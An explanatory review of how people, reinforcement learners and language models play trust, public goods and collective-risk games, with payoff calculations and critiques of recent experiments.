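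Researchers can control for attitudes to risk by comparing two games with the same payoffs. In the first, the investor can take $10 for each player or rely on the trustee, who then chooses between $15 each and a split of $8 for the investor and $22 for itself. The investor names the lowest probability *p* of getting the $15 split at which it would give up the certain $10. An investor that cares only about its own average payoff needs 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) to be at least 10, so *p* must be at least 2/7, or about 29%. In the second game, chance picks the split rather than the trustee, and the investor again names its lowest *p*. Appetite for risk should affect both answers equally, so any difference between them comes from having to rely on another player's choice.

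A related experiment offered people either a gamble with a 46% chance of winning or a trustee with a 46% chance of reciprocating. Only 29% took the gamble, but 54% trusted the person. So a taste for risk can't explain all of the trust people show.

Trustees may also return money out of generosity, not to repay trust. A control for this would give the trustee the same sum without any investor having chosen to send it. Xie and colleagues did not include this control, so their results are better evidence about trust than about trustworthiness.

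### When Q-learners come to trust

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, studied Q-learners in a simplified trust game. The investor either keeps its endowment of 1 or sends all of it, and the trustee returns either half of the tripled sum or nothing. If the trustee returns half, both players earn 1.5. If it returns nothing, it earns 3 and the investor earns 0. If the investor doesn't invest, it keeps 1 and the trustee earns 0. Two learners swapped roles every round. Each had a separate Q-table for each role and used the previous round's outcome as the state.

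Trust became common when the learners gave heavy weight to past experience (low α) and to future payoffs (high γ). In that region, over 60% of play combined trusting as investor with reciprocating as trustee. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this happened in three stages:

1. Betrayal paid better at first, so trustees betrayed and investors learned to stop investing.
2. After about 100 rounds, betrayal had lost its advantage because there was little left to take, and trustees began to try reciprocating.
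3. Investors learned to invest after reciprocation and to withhold after betrayal. This made reciprocation pay, which in turn made investing pay.

With a learning rate (α) of 0.9, new outcomes quickly overwrote old ones, and the learners forgot what they had learned from earlier betrayals. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.1, they gave future investments too little weight compared with the immediate gain from betrayal. Frequent random moves also undermined trust.

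The reasoning behind grim trigger also applies when the roles are fixed and the investor never invests again after a betrayal. For each unit invested, a trustee who always returns a share ω keeps (1 − ω)*g* per round, which is worth (1 − ω)*g*/(1 − γ) in the long run. A trustee who betrays the investor by keeping everything gets *g* once. Reciprocating is therefore at least as good if γ ≥ ω, regardless of the multiplier *g*. The investor needs ω to be at least 1/*g* to break even, so trust can last if ω lies between 1/*g* and γ.

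The simulations roughly match this, even though the learners swapped roles. At γ = 0.9, trust appeared once the returned share passed about 1/*g* and disappeared above about 0.8, an upper limit that was largely independent of the multiplier. Zheng and colleagues interpret this limit as a desire for a fair division. That explanation seems unnecessary, because the learners pursue only their own payoffs and the calculation gives a similar limit without any concern for fairness.

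People also trust less when they have no future dealings with each other to protect. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues cites experiments in which experienced players trusted much less when the number of rounds was fixed than when the game could go on indefinitely.

Trust is much harder to learn when partners keep changing. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 investors and 120 trustees who kept fixed roles and were matched at random each round. With fixed payoffs, the investor invested and the trustee proved trustworthy in at most 21% of interactions, even at high multipliers. Each investor kept its own record of each trustee but met any given one only about once in 120 rounds, so it could do little to punish a betrayal. This probably explains much of the difference from the two-player result.

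The investments that did occur reflected appetite for risk more than trust. Guo and colleagues made losses count double for some investors, normally for others and half for the rest. At a multiplier of 4.6, successful trust occurred in 1.2%, 4.4% and 26.9% of their interactions respectively. Trustees behaved well only about half the time. The investors for whom losses counted half invested about 60% of the time, whether their last outcome was good or bad. Valuing future payoffs did help a little, since these investors then began investing at lower multipliers than when they ignored the future.

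Reputation can help Q-learners if the reward for it is large enough. The 2026 review describes models on networks in which reputation raised both trust and total wealth. Guo and colleagues gave trustees a bonus for improving their reputation, but it was small compared with the gain from betrayal. For a trustee with one investor at a multiplier of 4.6, even the largest bonus would have had to be almost ten times larger for honesty to earn more than betrayal within the round.

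### Language models as investors and trustees

In 2024, Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 closely matched human trust. They gave the models 53 invented personas. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9, while people sent $6.0. It also preferred trusting a person to taking an equivalent gamble, by 72% to 21%. In repeated games, the share returned stayed stable until the last round in 14 of 16 GPT-4 pairs, compared with 9 of 16 GPT-3.5 pairs.

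The dictator game weakens that conclusion. GPT-4 sent $6.3 even when the trustee could return nothing, so only $0.6 of its investment depended on a possible return, a quarter of the human figure. The controls changed GPT-4's behavior in the same direction as people's, but most of what looked like trust was probably generosity.

More recent work finds large differences between models. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) showed 20 models five earlier exchanges and asked them to predict what share a trustee would return. They used each answer to generate the next five exchanges and repeated this 30 times, so that the predictions came to reflect the model's own prior rather than the starting examples. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human distribution (mean 37.2%), while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower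 returns.

These are predictions about other players, not measurements of how the models play. Yan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1's expectations predicted its own returns as trustee. The typical error was 0.119, only slightly lower than the 0.127 they got with human data instead.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested actual play in an investment game that continued indefinitely, with a new partner every round. In one condition, both players could post a public message about the other's behaviour after each round. The researchers call this gossip. The table shows the average share of resources invested and the average share of the tripled sum returned.

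| Model | Invested: no gossip → gossip | Returned: no gossip → gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 39% → 47% | 67% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 20% → 42% | 13% → 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% → 70% | 0% → 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% → 24% | 27% → 30% |
| o4-mini | 0% → 32% | 0% → 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% → 15% | 0% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
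| Kimi-K2 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The two DeepSeek rows are the most informative because they come from one model. With reasoning switched on, it invested nothing when nobody would hear about a betrayal and 70% when everyone would. Reasoning seems to have made its trust depend more on incentives. GPT-4o Mini returned two thirds of what it received even though its partner couldn't repay it or expose it, which looks more like generosity than strategy.

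The levels call for some caution. Zhu and colleagues told every agent to be self-interested and rational, so an investment of zero may show only that a model follows instructions. In the gossip condition, the prompt also included a reminder that messages could affect how others treated the agent later. Each model had only five runs, and the standard error on DeepSeek's 70% was 19 percentage points. The table also appears to list a trustee who received nothing as having returned 0%, so Kimi-K2's zeros don't show that it is untrustworthy.

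The split between human-like averages and strategic play also appears in other games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes one body of research in which models resemble people in aggregate and another in which more capable models are more deterministic. The trust game may also be a poor fit for machines. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) used 36 versions of the investment prompt and found that building rapport beforehand reduced DeepSeek's investments when the stakes were higher. It recommends moving beyond games designed around the practical limits of human experiments.

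One alternative is to measure how much an agent gives up to check a teammate's work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game with no history with its teammates and 1.3 when a scripted teammate had always been reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checks fell only from 6.2 to 5.7. The teammates in that game share a goal, so fewer checks show confidence in a partner's accuracy. The investment game, by contrast, tests whether an agent expects a partner to be honest when the partner would earn less by being honest.

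### The simultaneous version

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the game to two actions per player, chosen at the same time. Each cell lists the investor's payoff first.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor doesn't invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Sharing is a dominated action for the trustee, because keeping earns it 20 instead of 10 if the investor invests and 4 instead of 2 if the investor doesn't. The investor has no dominated action at first, since investing is better if the trustee shares. Once the investor rules out the trustee sharing, its best choice is not to invest, and both players earn 4. All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in this version.

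The investor's move is still evidence of what it expects the trustee to do. If it thinks the trustee will share with probability *p*, it expects to earn 10*p* on average by investing and 4 + 2*p* by not investing. A self-interested investor that doesn't invest must therefore think that *p* is at most one half.

The trustee's move reveals much less than in the original game. A trustee who can't see whether the investor has invested can't knowingly repay trust. If it keeps, it might be willing to exploit an investor, or it might expect no investment and be protecting its payoff of 4. Sharing lowers its payoff by 2 even when the investor has sent nothing, whereas in the original game a trustee who receives nothing has nothing to give up. The two-action version also can't show cautious trust, such as sending $2 to see what comes back, or whether a trustee returns a larger share when the investor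 has risked more.

The Q-learners in *Decoding trust* also chose their moves simultaneously, but because the game was repeated, each could respond in the next round to what the other had just done.

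## Public goods games

In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses between cooperating and defecting. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players. A *free rider* contributes little or nothing and still receives an equal share.

### The payoff formula

Suppose that *N* players each start with *e* tokens, player *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by *r*. If *C* is the sum of all contributions, player *i* ends with

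πᵢ = *e* − *c*ᵢ + (*r*/*N*) × *C*.

The ratio *m* = *r*/*N* is the *marginal return per person*, the amount each player receives for every token that anyone contributes. If *m* is below 1, a player loses 1 − *m* on each token they contribute, whatever the others do, so contributing is dominated and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. But the group receives *r* for each token, so if *r* is above 1, it earns most when everyone contributes everything. The game is a social dilemma whenever *r* lies between 1 and *N*.

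Take ten players with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 3, so that *m* is 0.3. Each player contributes everything or nothing.

| Contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 30 | – | 300 |
| Nine | 27 | 37 | 280 |
| One | 3 | 13 | 120 |
| None | – | 10 | 100 |

A single free rider gains 7 tokens and costs the other nine players 3 each. The gain is 7 however many others contribute, so, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a refusal to contribute reveals nothing about what a self-interested player expects from the others. It takes four contributors for each of them to end with more than the 10 tokens they would have if nobody contributed. (Some versions add a target that the group must reach to avoid a loss, which changes the incentives.)

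### Retaliation in a larger group

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can punish a partner by defecting. In the ten-player game, if a player responds to one free rider by withholding its own 10 tokens, the free rider loses 3 tokens, but so does each of the eight players who contributed. The retaliator looks to them like a second free rider, so they may stop contributing too.

Retaliation can still sustain cooperation in theory. If everyone plays grim trigger and any single defection sets it off, the formula for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives a threshold of (37 − 30)/(37 − 10), or about 0.26. That is easy to meet, but cooperation is fragile in a large group. If each player fails to contribute by accident in 1% of rounds, at least one accident occurs in about 2% of rounds for a pair and almost 10% for a group of ten. If each of the other nine players independently has a 90% chance of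 following grim trigger, the chance that all nine do is only 39%.

A player's influence on the others also shrinks as the group grows. With two players, switching from full contribution to none lowers the contribution the partner sees from 100% to 0%. With ten, the same switch lowers the average contribution each other player sees by about 11 percentage points. If the multiplier stays at 3 while the group grows to 100, the marginal return also falls to 0.03.

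When players see only the total contributed, it is harder for them to tell who is free riding. If ten players start with ten tokens each, a pool of 90 could mean that one player gave nothing or that every player kept one token. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of people could maintain a public good in a simulated world when they could recognise one another and track reputations, but failed when they were anonymous. Learning agents built to seek a good reputation showed the same difference.

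### Human contributions and costly punishment

People usually contribute a fair amount at first and less as the game goes on, according to experiments reviewed in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Conditional cooperation can explain the decline even if no one becomes greedier. If everyone starts by giving 50% of their endowment and then gives 80% of the previous round's average, contributions fall to about 7% by the tenth round. In a model of this kind in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%, matching the human pattern.

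Most language models in that benchmark did not follow this pattern. Of the eleven with complete data, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. Eight of the eleven made opening contributions that were within a preset margin of people's, but none made final contributions that close. Comparing only the first round would have made the models' behavior look much more human than it was.

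*Costly punishment* lets a player pay to reduce another player's payoff. It avoids the main problem with withholding contributions because it singles out one player. Suppose that each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. In the ten-player game, spending three tokens would remove nine, more than the free rider's gain of 7. But punishing is itself a contribution to the group, since the punisher pays and everyone benefits if the free rider starts contributing. A self-interested player would leave it to others, and in a final round nobody would have a reason to do it.

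In a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), players chose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Many avoided the sanctioning group at first, but by the end about 93% had joined it. Its members contributed an average of 18.3 out of 20 tokens and punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

### Reinforcement learners and the size of the return

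Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, placed Q-learners on a grid where each belonged to several overlapping groups of five. A learner's state was its own last move and the number of other contributors. Cooperation was absent when the marginal return was below about 0.53, moderate between about 0.53 and 0.80, and high above 0.80. With five players, these thresholds correspond to multipliers of about 2.7 and 4. Players who copied their more successful neighbours, instead of learning from their own payoffs, began to cooperate only when the marginal return reached about 0.96.

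The lower threshold comes from taking turns. Suppose two players alternate, so that each contributes a token in the round after the other did. Contributing costs 1 − *m* now, and the other player's contribution brings *m* in the next round, which a learner with discount factor γ values at γ*m*. Alternating therefore beats never contributing if γ*m* exceeds 1 − *m*, or

*m* > 1/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.9 the rule gives 0.526, and random exploration raises this slightly. If the rule carries over to larger groups, the multiplier learners need grows roughly in proportion to group size. For ten players it would be about 5.4, so a multiplier of 3 would be far too low. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a related model in which letting players sit out lowered the threshold further.

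Group size matters more directly when free riding can damage the good itself. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied a game with a prosperous state, where the multiplier is *r*ₐ, and a degraded state, where it is the lower *r*ᵦ. The chance of degradation equals the share of players who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. In a group of *k*, a lone defector saves 1 − *r*ₐ/*k* per token but has a 1/*k* chance of causing a bad round, which costs it *r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ. Always cooperating is stable only if

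*k* < *r*ₐ + γ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ).

The formula assumes that the last term is at least 1. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ close to 1, the limit is about 4.4, so groups of up to four can sustain cooperation. In simulations with these values, cooperation was rarer in larger groups. Without the degraded state, defection was the only equilibrium at any value of γ. This result is for learners that observed the state of the good but not one another's past moves.

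*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied a related game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each Q-learner played with between 1 and 12 neighbours. Cooperation was highest with three or four neighbours, rather than with the fewest. A learner with many neighbours has to learn a separate response to each possible number of cooperators, and its behaviour became erratic.

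Learners don't always contribute because of reciprocity. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) gave five Q-learners no memory of earlier rounds, so none could reward or punish the others. With a marginal return of 0.9, each would have earned slightly more by keeping its tokens, yet at high learning rates and low discount factors they contributed about 85% of the time. They contributed at similar rates when the return was 1.1, where each earned more by contributing. Each learner's payoff depended mostly on the other four, so its estimates only weakly reflected the value of its own move. The contribution rate alone therefore could not show whether the learners were cooperating or had learned poorly.

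### Reasoning models and free riding

Reasoning models are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models from the same developers in a single-round game with four players. Each player had 100 points to contribute or keep. The pool was doubled and split equally, so each point contributed returned 0.5 points to every player (a marginal return of 0.5). The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

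| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

The effect goes in the same direction in every row, but Claude reasoned at length and still contributed. DeepSeek-V3 kept its points most of the time even without explicit reasoning, and later studies have found free riding in other non-reasoning models.

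The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, because their developers trained them differently. Li and Shirado therefore also prompted GPT-4o to reason. When it had to write out 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by about 58%. These results are better evidence that reasoning itself lowers contributions, because the model stayed the same.

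In a one-shot game, free riding maximises a player's own payoff, so a model that reasons its way to free riding has not miscalculated. But Li and Shirado described the best strategy as uncertain and never told the models to maximise their points. The reasoning models seem to have adopted that goal on their own.

In the repeated version, groups of GPT-4o and o1 agents played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. These figures appear to be group gains over the starting endowments, out of a maximum of 4,000. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%, and they converged on a rate below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o groupmates, but less than they would have in a cooperative group. Both models adjusted towards the other, so neither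 is well described as having a fixed habit of contributing or free riding.

Reasoning also made OpenAI's models less likely to punish. When another player had taken points from a third, GPT-4o gave up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. For DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models, the effect varied by game.

### A choice of groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the human experiment in which players choose between groups. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined the sanctioning or the sanction-free group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The multiplier was 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group then received another 20 tokens, each of which they could spend to give someone one token or remove three from someone. The researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so an agent could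 punish a low contribution but could not track the agent who made it across rounds.

The table counts a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free riding. The last five rows are reasoning models.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
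| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. This is weak evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation, because the high-effort and o1-preview results come from single runs. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation.

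The models also enforced cooperation differently from people, with all of them rewarding more than they punished. Rewarding leaves the group with more tokens, because a reward moves a token from one member to another while a punishment destroys four. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. By that formula, high-effort o3-mini should have earned about 47.5 tokens per round, but it earned 37.0, presumably because of punishment. That is less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

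Because agents could choose their group, the incentive to free ride varied with group size. The marginal return was 0.23 when all seven agents joined the same group and 0.8 in a group of two, while an agent alone in its group would have gained by contributing everything. Average contributions therefore reflect both the agents' willingness to contribute for others' benefit and the groups they ended up in.

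Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game with other settings, once each. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, while o1-mini contributed least at 2.5, where each contributed token returned the most to both the giver and the other players. Describing the game as a community project cut o1-mini's free riding from 69% to 46%. Wording could matter more in studies that tell the agents why contributing is good for the group. For example, the instructions in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) explain that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high than when everyone keeps their tokens.

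### Groups with fixed cooperators

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the ten-player game with a multiplier of 3 to test whether a few reliable cooperators can change a group. In each game, none, one or two of the ten players followed a script and always contributed everything, while the rest were language models running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In public games, agents saw what each player contributed, while in anonymous games they saw only the average. Hu and colleagues told half the groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and the other half that it would continue indefinitely. They ran each combination three times, for 108 games in total.

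Without scripted cooperators, contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined. In the statistical model's reference condition, the decline was about 3 percentage points per round. One scripted cooperator offset nearly all of this decline, and with two, contributions rose by about 1 point per round. Making contributions public had about as much effect as adding one cooperator. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded most, while GPT-4.1's contributions started highest but declined fastest when there were no cooperators. Hu and colleagues give no separate estimate of how knowing the last round affected contributions.

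After the tenth round, each agent played once more, with 10 new tokens and nine strangers. The agents kept a summary of their beliefs but no record of play. Having played with scripted cooperators did not significantly change their contributions overall. The choice of model mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed generous, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings rather than adopting a norm of cooperation. The transfer test supports the narrower claim that ten rounds with cooperators had little lasting effect. But the agents took only the short summary into the last game, and a longer record might have carried more over. The last game also removed the scripted cooperators, the familiar group and the prospect of further rounds all at once, so a drop in contributions can't show which of these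 had sustained them.

Another problem with the ten-round game is that agents carried their wealth from round to round. A marginal return of 0.3 makes free riding the best choice within a single round, but a contribution also makes the other players richer, and they may contribute part of that wealth later. If the other nine always contribute half of what they have, a token contributed with two rounds still to come returns 0.30 to the contributor at once, 0.41 in the next round and 0.75 in the one after, or about 1.45 in total. A selfish agent could therefore contribute in the early rounds and stop near the end. Scripted cooperators strengthen this incentive because they reinvest everything, so agents that seemed to follow their example may have contributed partly out of self-interest.

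The agents also predicted what others would contribute. In groups with two scripted cooperators, they underestimated the average more and gave less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as free riding on the cooperators' guaranteed contributions. But two players who always give 100% also raise the average. If the other agents give 50%, the average that each of them faces rises from 50% to 61%. An agent that ignored the cooperators would therefore seem more pessimistic even if its attitude hadn't changed.

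GPT-4.1 was an exception. When its contributions were public and the group had two scripted cooperators, it gave more than it expected others to give. Hu and colleagues think it was trying to look generous because its training rewarded approval. But this was also the only combination of conditions after which GPT-4.1 gave noticeably more to the strangers, who knew nothing of its earlier conduct. That result fits poorly with the idea that its generosity was only for show.

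### Telling a disposition from a response

A contribution in a one-shot game can't be an attempt to influence later play, but it can come from generosity, a rule of thumb or a misunderstanding of the payoffs. Varying the marginal return helps separate these explanations. A generous player should give more as the return rises, because it loses less on each token and others gain more. Llama's steady 94%, by contrast, looks like a rule of thumb. If the return is above 1, a player that still withholds its tokens has probably misunderstood the game.

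In a repeated game, an agent that gives more when grouped with cooperators may be copying them, reciprocating, protecting its reputation or hoping to keep the others contributing. If all the other players are scripted, there are fewer possible explanations, because the agent cannot change their behaviour. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, at least seven of the other nine players could still react to the agent. Comparing public with anonymous play in a fully scripted group, with wealth reset every round, would separate the effect of visible examples from the effect of having something to gain.

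## The collective-risk game

The collective-risk game is a *threshold* public goods game in which players try to avoid a loss. Contributions to a threshold game bring a benefit only if their total reaches a target, whereas in a linear public goods game every token in the pool brings the same return. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 as an experiment on climate change, in which a group had to pay enough to avert a disaster that could cost all its members their savings.

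### The rules and the equilibria

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had language models play the following version of the game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they did not give. If it falls short, a single lottery destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Players never get their contributions back. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

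If *X* is the final pool, the players together keep 240 − *X* when they reach the target and an average of (1 − *p*)(240 − *X*) when they miss it. In both cases they keep more when the pool is smaller, so the best outcome for the group is either a pool of exactly 120, which leaves 20 units per player, or an empty pool, which leaves an average of 40(1 − *p*) per player. Reaching the target is better when 20 exceeds 40(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one half.

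| Risk *p* | Average payoff if the pool is exactly 120 | Average payoff if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 |

Below one half, a group that reaches the target has made itself poorer on average, so a large contribution doesn't always help the group.

Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at every *p* below 1. If the other five players give nothing, a player who gives everything raises the pool only to 40, short of the target, and each unit given is one less to keep if the disaster doesn't strike. At *p* = 1, a group that misses the target loses everything anyway, so a player who contributed ends up no worse off.

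The other equilibria have a pool of exactly 120. A player who gives *x*ᵢ then keeps 40 − *x*ᵢ. Giving any less makes the group miss the target, and a player who is going to cause that does best to give nothing and expect 40(1 − *p*). Staying is a best response if

40 − *x*ᵢ ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or *x*ᵢ ≤ 40*p*.

Six contributions within this limit can total 120 only if *p* is at least one half. At *p* = 0.9, a player would give up to 36 units rather than let the group fail. The equal split is therefore an equilibrium, but so is an outcome where five players give 24 each and the sixth gives nothing. The players have to agree on who contributes as well as whether to contribute.

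These equilibria depend on the players knowing the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which a known threshold made collective action almost certain, while uncertainty about its location turned the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperation collapsed. Suppose *p* is 0.9, everyone has given 20, and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 160. Giving one more unit costs the giver 0.55 on average, because the giver has a 45% chance of losing that unit anyway. It raises the chance of success by 1/80, which is worth about 0.23 to the giver and 1.35 to the group.

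### How people play

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which each person started with €40 and the group's contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change if they reached €120. If the group fell short, the risk of losing the money they had kept was 10%, 50% or 90%. No group reached the target at 10%. Only about half did at 90%, even though success would have left each member with €20 on average, compared with an average of €4 at most after failure.

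Deciding when to give is part of the difficulty. Early contributions signal willingness to cooperate, while waiting lets a player see whether others will contribute. In the evolutionary simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012), players who held back early and made up the shortfall later outcompeted players who gave a steady fair share.

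### Five models at eleven levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues tested one commercially deployed model from each of five developers in 3,950 games. They first had groups of six copies of the same model play ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The prompt gave the rules and the full history of contributions, but it left out the running total and did not tell the model what to aim for.

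The table shows the average number of units each player gave at three risk levels. The last two columns cover all eleven levels. "Payoff lost" is the share of the best attainable average payoff that the group failed to earn.

| Model | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 | Reached target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
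| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |

At *p* = 0.9, all copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 2 in every round, the group hit the target exactly, and no copy could have gained by deviating. But they did almost the same at every other risk level, including zero. At *p* = 0.9, an agent that always gives 2 plays identically to one that works out that 2 is the right amount. Success among copies of one model therefore can't show that the model adapts to its situation, but varying the risk can show whether it does.

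Success rates also don't show wasted contributions. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target, on average before the end of round 7, and each player then gave another 13 units. Qwen3-235B gave 2 units in 99% of its decisions in the first nine rounds and nothing in 95% of its decisions in the last round. All 110 of its groups would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution in the last round.

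GPT-5.6 Luna's failures look more strategic. Across all games with the standard prompt, it gave nothing in the last round in 2% of cases where the group needed its contribution, but in 53% of cases where the other five players could reach the target by giving 2 each. Giving nothing in the second situation is sensible for one player, but dangerous when all six are copies of the same model, because several may do it at once. Luna's groups succeeded 92% of the time when they entered the last round exactly on pace, but only 27% of the time when they were ahead of pace, because too many copies left the last contribution to the others.

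### Caution, concern for the group and wording

Contributing the same amount at every positive risk could come from caution. A player who gives 20 and reaches the target keeps 20 for certain, while at *p* = 0.1 a player who gives nothing has a 90% chance of keeping 40. Economists measure aversion to proportional losses with a coefficient that is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player with a coefficient of 0.85 or more would prefer the certain 20. At 1 or more, the player would reject any chance of ending with nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved as such a player would, giving nothing at zero risk and about 20 at every positive risk.

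Four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk as they did at other risk levels. Neither caution nor concern for the group's payoff can explain this. At zero risk, everyone keeps their savings whatever the pool holds, and nobody receives the units given, so contributing is a dominated action that also makes the group poorer.

The prompt's wording is a more plausible explanation. The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account", so a model might have responded as if the money did some good, as it did in the original experiment. The prompt also told players that the group "must" reach 120, and a model could reasonably have treated reaching 120 as its task. Huynh and colleagues therefore tested a neutral version with a "shared account" and a "threshold" on which the outcome depended. They also tested a version that added a goal, telling the model that only its own final cash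 payoff mattered.

| Average units given by | *p* = 0, standard prompt | *p* = 0, neutral wording | *p* = 0, goal stated | *p* = 0.1, goal stated | *p* = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
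| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording changed little, so moral language was not the main cause. But the neutral prompt still mentioned an average of 2 per player per round and gave an example of someone who contributed 2 every time. Another version removed those hints but kept the moral language. It didn't significantly lower any model's average contribution, and Qwen3-235B's rose from about 18 to 35. Huynh and colleagues didn't test the version without hints at zero risk, and no version removed both the hints and the moral language, so the models may still have been following a suggestion in the text.

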